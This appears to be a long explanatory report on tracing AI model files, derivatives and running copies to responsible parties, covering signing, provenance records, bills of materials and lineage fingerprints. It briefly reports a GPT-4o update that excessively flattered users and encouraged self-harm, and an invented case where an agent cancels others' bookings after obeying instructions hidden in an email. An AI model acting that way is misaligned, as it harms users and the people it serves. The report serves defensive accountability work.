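# Tracking and Attributing Running Copies of AI Models

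## From a file of weights to a responsible person

Model attribution means establishing which AI model carried out an action, whose machine it ran on and for whom it acted. People need it to shut down a malfunctioning system, to find other copies with the same fault, or to work out whom to sue. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find that aircraft's maintenance history. AI models have no such number by default. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, sums up the problem as the question "Which AI Did It?", which a court must answer before it can hold anyone accountable.

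Many of the available tools come from software supply-chain security, the discipline of checking that the program on a computer is the one its publisher made. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that openly shared models carry supply-chain risks too, such as an attacker swapping a model for something malicious, and that publishers could sign models much as they sign software. Signing helps verify the file, but most of the difficulty lies in tracing the file to a responsible person.

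### Weights, copies and instances

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are useful. A comparatively short program combines the weights with a numerical encoding of the input to compute the output. Seven billion weights at two bytes each make a 14-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

A copy of a weights file has the same bits in the same order as the original, and a computer running it does the same arithmetic. Examining two identical files therefore can't show which came first, and an answer from one copy contains nothing that rules out the other as its source. Anyone who wants to tell copies apart has to look outside the file, at machines, accounts and logs, or put a different mark in each copy before handing it over.

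Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and many people who do so change them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Merging combines the weights of several models, pruning removes some weights, and quantization, the most common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. Each of these produces a derivative, a new file with different contents. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that people who run models on their own computers typically use a compressed file, often made by a third party, rather than the weights that the developer signed. Models made by supervised fine-tuning alone account for 21% of the downloads counted in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

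The website Hugging Face, the main public library of models, had more than 2 million public models in 2025 by its own count (Hugging Face, 2026). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models on the site. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had eighteen direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own, yet the tree reached 146 derivatives over five generations. The links come from labels attached to the models on the site, so a derivative without a parent label is missing from its family tree.

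Alibaba and Hugging Face, the companies best placed to count derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, give different totals. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Hugging Face's own report that month, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448 on its site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba may be including other platforms or using a looser definition. Both totals count published files, and the number of machines running them could be much higher or lower, because one download can supply a thousand servers or sit unused on a disk.

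A running copy is one set of weights loaded on particular hardware and answering requests. A busy service keeps many running copies of the same file and can send each request to whichever is free. An agent instance is one continuing run of a model with its own task, memory, tools and permissions. Many instances can share a running copy, and one instance can use several in turn. Arbel and colleagues note that even a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

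The boundary between one instance and the next is partly a matter of convention. Chan and colleagues define an instance by its user and interaction history, so an unbroken chat session is one instance, but asking the model to regenerate an answer starts another. They acknowledge that this simple definition ignores memory. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers reaches a similar view from philosophy: users talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

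### Five questions

Tracing an action to a responsible person therefore means answering five questions.

1. Which file is this?
2. What was it made from?
3. Which machine is running it?
4. Which agent instance acted?
5. Who answers for it?

Answering one question about attribution helps little with the next, as an invented case shows. Tolland, a freight company, downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own correspondence. It rents four servers from a cloud firm, loads a copy on each, and runs twenty agents that book shipments for twenty clients. Warehouse staff then discover that an agent has cancelled two hundred bookings belonging to somebody else.

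An investigator gets access to Tolland's storage and finds the file, which Tolland calls release 3. That answers the first question. The investigator can't tell from the file which model it came from, because fine-tuning changed the weights and they no longer match any published model. If Tolland's records name the parent model, the investigator knows where a defect might have come from and which other models might have inherited it, but not where release 3 is running. It could be on the four servers, on an engineer's laptop, or with a contractor who left in the spring.

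Suppose next that good evidence shows release 3 was running on the second server when the bookings were cancelled. All twenty agents sent requests to that server within the hour, but a log shows that the cancellations came from the fourteenth, which was working for a furniture importer. The importer's clerk had asked it only to confirm deliveries. It cancelled the bookings after reading an email in which a stranger had hidden instructions.

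Five parties may share responsibility for what the agent did. The importer is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acted. Tolland is the operator, the party in control of the service. The stranger wrote the instructions, the developer released a model that followed them, and the cloud firm supplied the machine. Technical records can establish what each of them did, but dividing the blame is a matter for contracts and law.

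An investigator could also start from the cloud firm's billing records, which might lead to Tolland within an hour without any knowledge of the model. That may be enough for a deliberate fraud, but not to prevent a repetition, because the remedy depends on where the fault lay. A flaw in the parent's weights could affect every derivative of that model. If Tolland introduced the flaw in fine-tuning, it affects whoever holds release 3. The stranger's email affected a single instance, so shutting down the other nineteen agents would penalize clients whose agents were unaffected.

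### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The standard tool for the first question is a hash, a short number that a program computes from the whole contents of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file flips about half the bits of the hash, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show, for practical purposes, that two files are identical. Hashes do little to answer the second question, because different hashes show only that the files differ. The hash of release 3 is no more similar to its parent's hash than to that of an unrelated file.

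A digital signature connects a hash to the holder of a private key, who publishes a matching public key. In the procedure *Sentry* (2025) describes for signing a model, software computes a hash of the model's contents, then signs that short number instead of the many gigabytes of data. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file.

A certificate links a public key to its owner's name and is signed by an organisation that others already trust. Browsers check one whenever they open a secure website. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), Sigstore, the signing system that Meiklejohn and colleagues propose for models, issues short-lived certificates to publishers who log in with an existing account and records each signature in a public log.

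A valid signature shows who vouched for a file, but not that the file is safe or is what the signer claims. Liu and Tsai describe a dishonest party who takes a developer's signed weights, inserts a backdoor while compressing them, and adds a new, valid signature to the result. A signature also usually sits in a separate file, so a person who copies the weights can leave it behind. Tolland's contractor could do that, and the copy would run just as well.

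### Provenance statements and remote attestation

For the second question, supply-chain tools offer the provenance statement, a signed record of who made a file, how, and from what. SLSA is a widely used framework for such records. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes its fields for the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of the ingredients. Tolland's statement would give the hashes of the parent model and of the training data, describe the fine-tuning run, and carry Tolland's signature. A reader still has to trust that Tolland, or the build service that wrote the record, told the truth.

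Remote attestation addresses the third question. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that isolates a program from the person who controls the machine. The TEE computes a hash of the software it loads, known as a measurement, and signs a report that a remote party can check. That party has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the soundness of the chip's design, but needs to trust Tolland much less.

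Supply-chain tools also call provenance statements "attestations", which makes them easy to confuse with remote attestation. A provenance statement describes how a file was made and stays true wherever the file goes, even if nobody ever runs it. Remote attestation covers one machine at one time, and its measurement is only a hash, which identifies release 3 but doesn't show what Tolland trained it on. An outsider who wants to know both how a model was made and whether a machine was running it needs both documents, and has to check that their hashes match.

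Neither document records what happens to the file in between. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that SLSA doesn't cover how a file travels from its builder to its user, and a file that its publisher uploads to two libraries has identical signatures in both. If a copy of release 3 turned up on a stranger's server, the documents could prove that Tolland made it but wouldn't show how it got there.

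### Who holds the weights

All of this is much easier when one company both develops and runs the model. A developer that keeps its weights private and serves the model from its own machines already knows which file is running, what went into it and where it is. Its logs can connect each request to an account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules and withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

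OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A library such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a real obstacle for casual misusers. But removal does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere, and a developer who publishes a corrected version cannot make anyone install it. The same report says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

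Central control also has limits. The account holder may be a reseller whose customers the developer has never met. Outsiders must trust the developer about what its logs contain unless they can check independently. Many arrangements fall between central control and open release. For example, a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers has logs for its own servers and can shut the model down there, but it has no control over copies on other servers.

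### Operators who want to prove what they run, and operators who do not

An operator's willingness to be identified matters more than possession of the weights. Suppose a hospital will buy Tolland's service only if Tolland can prove that only release 3 handles the hospital's orders. Tolland then has good reason to sign its files, keep provenance statements, rent servers with TEEs and give each agent an identifier. All four techniques require its cooperation.

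Someone running a fraud will not cooperate, and can discard the signature, use a machine without a TEE, rename the model and send requests under a false label. Chan and colleagues note that including an AI system's name in a program's requests proves nothing, since any attacker can copy the name. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for the link between an AI's action and a human principal. They argue that everyone who makes or uses AI agents, not just criminals, runs some risk of liability and will, other things equal, prefer that the link be hard to find.

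When an operator will not cooperate, an investigator needs evidence that the operator does not control, such as the records of cloud firms, banks and network providers. Some traits of a model's weights or outputs also survive modification and can indicate which family the model belongs to. These methods usually give probabilities rather than proof. Deliberate attempts to obscure a model's origin matter most here, but methods for dealing with them are among the least developed. Casper and colleagues list such attempts among the problems that current methods for inferring ancestry do not yet handle.

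Voluntary techniques can still put pressure on unwilling operators if honest ones adopt them widely enough for a missing proof to stand out. A telephone company, for example, could require an identifier before letting an agent place calls. Chan and colleagues favour a milder rule for now, under which services limit how fast unidentified agents can act but do not shut them out. Either rule works only where an agent has to go through a service that can enforce it, and only once identification is normal. Identification is still far from normal. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of provenance or forensic techniques in any of them. Some of those developers may use such techniques without reporting it, but while reputable developers publish so little, an investigator can infer almost nothing from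 a missing signature.

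## Signing model files and recording their origin

A published model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers that the model reads. Large models split their weights across several files. Someone could change the model's behaviour by altering the tokenizer alone. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends one signature for the whole folder. With separate signatures, users would have more to download and check, and someone could pass off a mixture of files from different releases as one model.

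### From a folder to a signature

If Tolland, the invented freight company, wanted to sign release 3, the work would go like this.

1. Signing software hashes every file in the folder. It can hash several files at once, and can hash a very large file in portions.
2. The software writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest, in a fixed layout, so that the same folder always gives the same manifest.
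3. The software signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature as a separate file.
4. If Tolland uses Sigstore, the software also enters the signature in a public log.
5. A person who downloads release 3 checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files again and compares each result with the list.

One wrong hash makes the check fail. The list has an entry for each file, so someone who needs only one of several formats in the folder can check just the files in that format. The Coalition advises producers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the files between training and publication. It advises users to verify after downloading and, ideally, again just before loading the model.

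Hashing hundreds of gigabytes takes a while, but most of the delay can be avoided by hashing the model as it downloads. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass after the download added up to 53%.

### Signing with an account instead of a long-lived key

A company that signs with the same private key for years has to guard it, because anyone who copies the key can sign anything in the company's name. Sigstore, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), replaces that key with one used for a single signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure for models. An engineer logs in to an existing account through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons, and the account provider issues a token confirming the login.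 Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links a new public key to that account. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. An automated training job can follow the same steps under its own identity.

The certificate expires before most people download the model, so they need the log to check that the certificate was valid when the model was signed. Sigstore's log stores the signature and the certificate, and the publisher distributes a proof of the log entry with the model. The log is a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which changing any old entry changes the hash at the top.

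Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models partly because the log rules out "split-view" attacks, in which different users receive different models under the same name. Sigstore's developers add that it stops a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. Both claims hold only if somebody reads the log. An insider with the right login can still produce a valid signature, but can't hide it from an employer that checks the log for entries in its name.

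How much a signature reveals about the signer depends on the account used. An address at Tolland's domain can be traced to Tolland, but a new free email address may not be traceable to anyone. The verification command also requires the user to name the expected account and its provider, so the user has to know in advance who should have signed.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS, gives these pieces a common format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that holds the list of hashes, a signature over the whole list and room for annotations. OMS works with any model format, and publishers don't have to repackage anything. They can sign through Sigstore, with a company certificate, with a certificate they issued to themselves, or with a bare key. The choice matters a lot for attribution,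 because a bare key on its own shows only that the same key-holder signed two releases, not who the key-holder is. The working group plans to add details such as training data sources, model version and the hardware used.

The Coalition wants producers to sign other claims, such as how a model was made or what it scored on a test. A reader who finds that a claim was false then knows which producer to trust less.

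### What SLSA asks of a build

Provenance statements are claims of this kind, and their value depends on who could have faked them. The current specification, SLSA's *Build*, grades a build on that basis.

| Level | What the build needs | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | An automatically generated provenance statement, which may be unsigned | Mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build service that writes and signs the statement itself | Tampering after the build |
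| L3 | A hardened service that keeps builds apart and keeps its signing key away from the customer's build steps | Tampering during the build |

A statement from Tolland's own training script could reach L1, where forgery is trivial according to SLSA. At L2, the cloud firm's service would write and sign the statement, so Tolland would have to attack the service to falsify it, though the attack might be easy. At L3, Tolland would have to exploit a weakness that is beyond most attackers' abilities.

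*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a white paper from Google, treats a training run as a software build, with the datasets and training code as the sources and the model as the finished package. It also lists ways in which training differs from a build. Engineers often improvise steps across several systems, with no central script. Because a run is long and expensive, many training tools let them add new data or code while it is under way. Datasets change as they are cleaned and copied, often without a new version number. A provenance statement that lists only the initial inputs could therefore be accurate and still omit something that shaped the model.

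With ordinary software, an outsider who doubts the record can repeat the build. Liu and Tsai cite rebuild tests in which more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical bit for bit. SLSA allows a service to generate L2 provenance afterwards from a reproducible build. Repeating a training run that took months on thousands of chips would be expensive, and would probably give different weights anyway. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* concludes that an auditor therefore can't be sure a given set of weights came from a given set of inputs. The record has to be accurate when it is first made, because an auditor can't check it against a second run.

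Working examples are small so far. *SLSA for Models*, a demonstration from the Sigstore project, generates provenance records for models trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of tiny images. It leaves to future work any training that uses specialised chips or takes more than a few hours. *Atlas* (2025) goes further by combining trusted hardware with transparency logs to record a pipeline from training to deployment. It tests a prototype on two pipelines.

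Compressing a model is a build step that is practical to repeat, but publishers rarely record enough information for others to do so. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on personal computers. Of the 198 that contained model weights, none recorded the build environment, which includes details such as the compiler and its settings, and the format has no field for it. Of these, 148 recorded everything on Liu and Tsai's checklist except the build environment and software version.

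Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four repositories with unusually detailed disclosures. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting for rounding and the precision chosen for each part of the model, seven matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. Recomputing the calibration statistics that guide the compression from the same text gave slightly different numbers, and therefore a different file, so publishers have to supply the original statistics. Publishers would need to add only a few lines and one file to disclose all of this. A successful rebuild would show that whoever compressed the model did so honestly, but not that the original weights were harmless.

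### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs for the products that contain it. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets.

The main formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM) are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX is an international standard, and its third version has separate fields for AI models and datasets. In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model" and a training dataset is a component of type "data", according to *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for adding AI checks to an SBOM-scoring tool.

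Governments have begun to agree on what an AI bill of materials should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for one, in seven groups. The elements for a model include its producer, version, licence and training method, and a hash of its weights. Each dataset entry should give the dataset's hash, origin and collection method, and state whether the data are personal, sensitive or under copyright. These items add to the general SBOM elements, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. Agencies from more than a dozen countries backed the update.

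The G7 guidance is less precise about the second of the five questions, what a model was made from. It puts a model's lineage in its general description, alongside its capabilities and limitations. A careful author could list the parent model as a separate component with its own hash. But if the author gave only the name of a model family, an investigator would not know which of its many releases Tolland had used. An author without access to the model file may enter its hash as unknown.

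None of these elements is mandatory, and the working group considers a bill of materials insufficient unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, which found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets and only 32% specified a licence.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of model signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature covers distribution to users but not training. One example page shows the badge on Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so NVIDIA is vouching for its copy of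 Meta's model.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tested a more automatic approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. Model authors don't have to do anything new, which removes the most obvious obstacle to adoption. But because Kaggle signs the model only at upload, the signature ties the files to the account that uploaded them, whether or not that account's owner trained the model.

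Hugging Face matters most because of its size, but the measurements of signing there are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. A commit is a recorded batch of changes, which its author can sign with a personal key. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the site's own "verified" label because Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys. Both studies predate OMS, and there seems to be no published count of OMS signatures on the site for 2025 or 2026.

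Programmers rarely sign their commits either. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) reports correct signatures on 9.65% of the commits that users pushed themselves, excluding those made by bots or signed automatically by GitHub. Signing rates will probably stay low wherever signing takes extra effort, so Kaggle's approach looks more promising than asking people to remember to sign.

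Signature checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin, a contributor to KServe, reports that enforcement at the point of use "remains manual". KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of machines, typically downloads a model from an address whose contents can change, and does not check the download against anything. Red Hat ships a tool that verifies OMS signatures, but only for the jobs an administrator points it to. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's downloader, but the proposal was still under review when the paper appeared in July 2026.

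### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that detects and removes personal information in text. Its address on Hugging Face was openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an imitation soon appeared at Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI repository that the security company discovered. The imitators had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation, and added instructions to run a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. In under 18 hours the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes those numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of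 the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it on 7 May.

HiddenLayer's report mentions no signature on either repository. If OpenAI had signed its release and a user had checked the imitation against OpenAI's identity before running anything, the check would have failed, because the imitators could not log in as OpenAI. Copying OpenAI's files and signature would not have helped them much, because the signed manifest would not have listed their script and a strict check rejects extra files. But a check limited to the weights would have passed and missed the dangerous script.

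Checking only that the repository had some valid signature would have been useless. The imitators could have signed everything under their own account, and under an arrangement like Kaggle's the site would have signed it for them. Visitors would then have seen a "signed" label beside the name Open-OSS, and anyone who had already mistaken Open-OSS for OpenAI would probably have found the label reassuring.

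The Coalition for Secure AI argues that nobody can pass off a model as another producer's if that producer signs everything it releases. This holds for users who know that the producer signs everything and who check for the signature. Signing doesn't protect someone who follows the instructions on the model's page and runs the script without checking. A library could protect those users by comparing the signer with the company named in the model card and withholding models where the two differ, but the library would have to adopt that policy itself, because signing alone doesn't enforce it.

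Signatures would have helped even less in finding the culprits. HiddenLayer linked the repository to six others through a nearly identical script, and tentatively to an earlier campaign through a shared server. It also published hashes of the harmful files, which let defenders recognise exact copies. A Sigstore entry would have added an account name and a time, but the attackers had used hundreds of fake accounts to like their repository and could easily have used another to sign it.

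Signatures are more useful when someone new takes over a familiar address. Hive Security describes how someone can re-register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and publish new files at the old address, where other people's software will keep downloading them automatically. Software that requires a known hash or the original signer's email address would reject the new files. If the certificate named only the Hugging Face account, the check might pass, because the newcomer now holds that name.

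### After the file leaves its publisher

Sigstore's log doesn't record when somebody copies release 3 or loads it on a server. Even a server that verifies the signature checks the files only at that moment. Kliukovkin notes that on KServe a model server can restart and reuse the files on disk without checking them again, and that a malicious program sharing the same space could alter them in the meantime.

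Modification is a bigger obstacle, because every derivative needs a new signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. The Coalition proposes chaining signatures, so that each derivative's signed record refers to its parent's. The chain breaks wherever a publisher doesn't sign. The Granite family tree was five generations deep, and one unsigned model near the top would leave all its descendants without a signed link to the original.

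Nobody has to continue the chain, and some publishers have a reason not to. A signature may clear a producer whose model somebody else altered, but if the model was defective from the start, the signature is excellent evidence of who published it. The Coalition therefore can't be right, as a general rule, when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A company that fears being sued over its derivative might prefer to upload it unsigned, from an account with no company name. An investigator who later found the file would have an unfamiliar hash and no record of its origin, and would have to look for fingerprints, the traits that a derivative keeps from its parent.

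## Tracing fine-tuned, merged and compressed derivatives

Suppose the contractor who left Tolland fine-tunes release 3 for a few days and uploads the result under a new name, without the signature. Fine-tuning has changed the weights slightly, so the file's hash matches no known file. But the new model is still mostly release 3. An investigator can read what the uploader declared about its origin, look for a mark Tolland planted beforehand, or measure traits the model inherited without anyone intending it.

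Reading the declaration takes almost no effort. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent in the "base_model" field of a model card, and the Granite family tree relies on such labels. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat an explicit entry as the most reliable evidence of ancestry they could get, and they excluded models without one from their benchmark. But the entry is self-reported, so the contractor could leave it blank or name another parent.

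A watermark can help identify a derivative even if the uploader lies about its origin. Before release, a developer might train a model to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret question, then ask suspect models that question later. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a way to plant such marks, which it and many other papers call fingerprints. The marks survived quantization, and most of the marked models kept them after fine-tuning on two public datasets. A developer can also give each recipient a different mark, which makes watermarks the best way to tell whose copy leaked. However, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can mark a model that is already public.

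For an unmarked model with an unhelpful model card, only fingerprints remain.

### Derived or independent?

Hu and colleagues frame the problem as a yes-or-no test of whether a suspect model was made by modifying a given base model or trained independently. A lineage test computes a similarity score for the pair and labels the suspect a derivative if the score passes a threshold. The test can produce a false positive, by labeling an independently trained model a derivative, or a false negative, by missing an actual derivative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

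Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing methods, but a test with a high AUC can still produce too many false positives for a particular use.

The choice of test depends on access. An investigator can examine the weights of an open-weight suspect directly, while a company that offers its model only as an online service reveals little more than its answers. (Checking which exact model a service is running is a separate problem with its own tests.)

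### Comparing weights

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, propose Trace, a fingerprint that compares two models using only their weights. A language model typically has a few dozen layers, and each layer in the models they describe contains seven kinds of large weight table, or matrix.

1. For each matrix, square every weight, add up the squares and take the square root. The result measures the overall size of the weights in that matrix.
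2. For each of the seven kinds of matrix, list the sizes from the first layer to the last.
3. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its lists to the length of the other model's by interpolation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two models' lists for each kind of matrix, then average the results.

A matrix W with weights wᵢⱼ has size t(W) = √(Σ wᵢⱼ²). This also equals √(Σ σₖ²), where the σₖ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Mathematicians call the set of singular values a spectrum, hence the name "spectral fingerprint".

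Chen and colleagues tried the method on 57 pairs of real models and on copies of those pairs with slight random noise added to the weights. The table gives the range of scores for the real pairs, along with scores for an older measure from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which correlates how widely the two models' weights vary from layer to layer.

| Relationship | Pairs | Trace | Older measure |
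|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 27 | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Same series, different sizes | 10 | 0.45 to 0.93 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Derivative and its base | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Any Trace threshold between 0.93 and 0.997 would have separated the derivatives from everything else without error. Distinguishing models in the same series from independent ones was harder, with an AUC of 0.850, and those scores were fragile. Adding noise too slight to affect how the models work cut the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma from 0.62 to 0.03. Noise barely changed the derivatives' scores, so Trace looks much better at finding derivatives than at identifying which company trained a model.

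Trace's score also stayed at 0.999 or above after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, pruning of 10% to 30% of the weights, and a merge, but each of these tests used only one or two starting models. The merge combined two derivatives of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The result scored 1.000 against both derivatives and their common base, so Trace could identify the model family but not which members of it had been merged.

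A second measure in the same paper compares the directions in which the matrices act most strongly, and its score falls as a model moves away from its base. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 examples and 0.889 after fine-tuning on 52,000. Compression also lowers the score. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.357 when compressed to four bits per weight, with no further training. An investigator could therefore use the score to judge how far a model had moved from its base, but not what had changed it.

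For Tolland, a high Trace score would show that the contractor's upload and release 3 have a common ancestor. It wouldn't show which came first, because the correlation is the same in either direction. The upload would probably match release 3's public parent about as well, so the contractor could claim to have started there. Tolland would need a watermark, or records from its own storage, to answer that claim.

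### Comparing answers

An investigator without access to a suspect model's weights can still ask the model questions. Free-form answers are hard to compare, because a new system prompt or a little fine-tuning can change the wording without changing the substance. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) instead uses multiple-choice questions and looks for shared mistakes. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where editors use shared variants to work out which copy descends from which.

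Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge. It keeps a question only if the source model gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options and prefers that answer by a clear margin, and if an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The investigator asks the suspect model each question four times, rotating the options, and the score is the fraction of the 160 replies that match the source model's answers. Building the fingerprint requires the source model's internal probabilities, but testing the suspect model requires only its text replies.

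The choice of questions makes a large difference in telling a derivative from an unrelated model. With 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its own instruction-tuned version on 32 and the same as the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B on 21. With 40 questions chosen by Stemma, the figures were 39 and 10.

The main test used 56 public models in seven family groups, with modifications that included fine-tuning, small add-on adapters, merging, quantization and distillation. Three groups came from the Qwen series, which made some unrelated pairs difficult to classify. Of the 770 pairs tested, 98 were related and 672 were unrelated. Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 19.4% for the best of four earlier methods.

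Much of that gap came from prompt format, because the earlier methods did badly when the source received plain text and the suspect received chat-style prompts. When every model received plain text, the best earlier method caught 81.6% and Stemma caught 89.8%. In another test with different system prompts, role-play instructions and sampling settings, Stemma caught 93.5%.

These are good results for a test that takes 38 seconds per suspect, but 1% of 672 pairs is only six or seven, so the false positive rate is a rough estimate. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can weaken its fingerprints, and Stemma's figures don't account for this. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing attribution on a score alone.

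### Unrelated models that look alike

Another group of methods compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that three of these methods were poor at ruling models out. At a threshold of 0.5, they wrongly matched 100%, 98% and 71% of 672 pairs of unrelated models.

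Part of the problem was that the usual similarity measure is biased upwards when each prompt produces thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred prompts. Tang and colleagues tested it on two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, and it returned 0.976, while a corrected version returned 0.001.

The correction didn't fix the methods, because unrelated models are similar internally. Seven models from different families had an average corrected similarity of 0.69. The same seven designs with random weights averaged 0.46, so training makes models more alike, probably because developers use similar data for similar tasks.

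The paper's own method, TrFP, measures how activations change from layer to layer, and it made no errors on the same pairs. Two older methods that compare weights also produced no false positives, but they missed 8% and 6% of the derivatives. One of them found almost no similarity between Llama 2 7B and versions that developers had cut to less than half its size. In their pruning test, Chen and colleagues removed individual weights rather than whole parts of the network, so the test doesn't show how well Trace would work on models cut down like these.

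Error rates can also vary widely between test sets. Hu and colleagues reported high detection rates and almost no false positives for their method, LLMPrint, on 693 modified versions of five base models. Qiu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 95% on a smaller benchmark. Zhang and colleagues, using the Stemma test set, got an AUC of 0.516, hardly better than guessing. Mismatched prompt formats explain some of this, but LLMPrint's AUC was only 0.615 even where the formats matched. In each paper, the researchers' own method scored best, so a benchmark from someone without a method to promote would be very useful.

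Some tests also leave out the hardest case, a model that belongs to none of the known families. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern associated with refusing a request, and it assigned all 76 derivatives in its test to the correct family out of six. The procedure always picks the closest family, so it would have mislabeled a model from a seventh. A separate check found almost no similarity between eight independently trained models, which suggests that a similarity threshold could catch such cases, but the 100% accuracy figure doesn't measure that.

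### Searching a million models

False positives become a serious problem when somebody searches a whole library. For example, a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model might search for every unlabelled derivative. Suppose the library holds 1,000,000 models, including 1,000 true derivatives, and the developer's test detects 95% of derivatives with a 1% false positive rate. The test would flag about 950 true derivatives and 9,990 other models.

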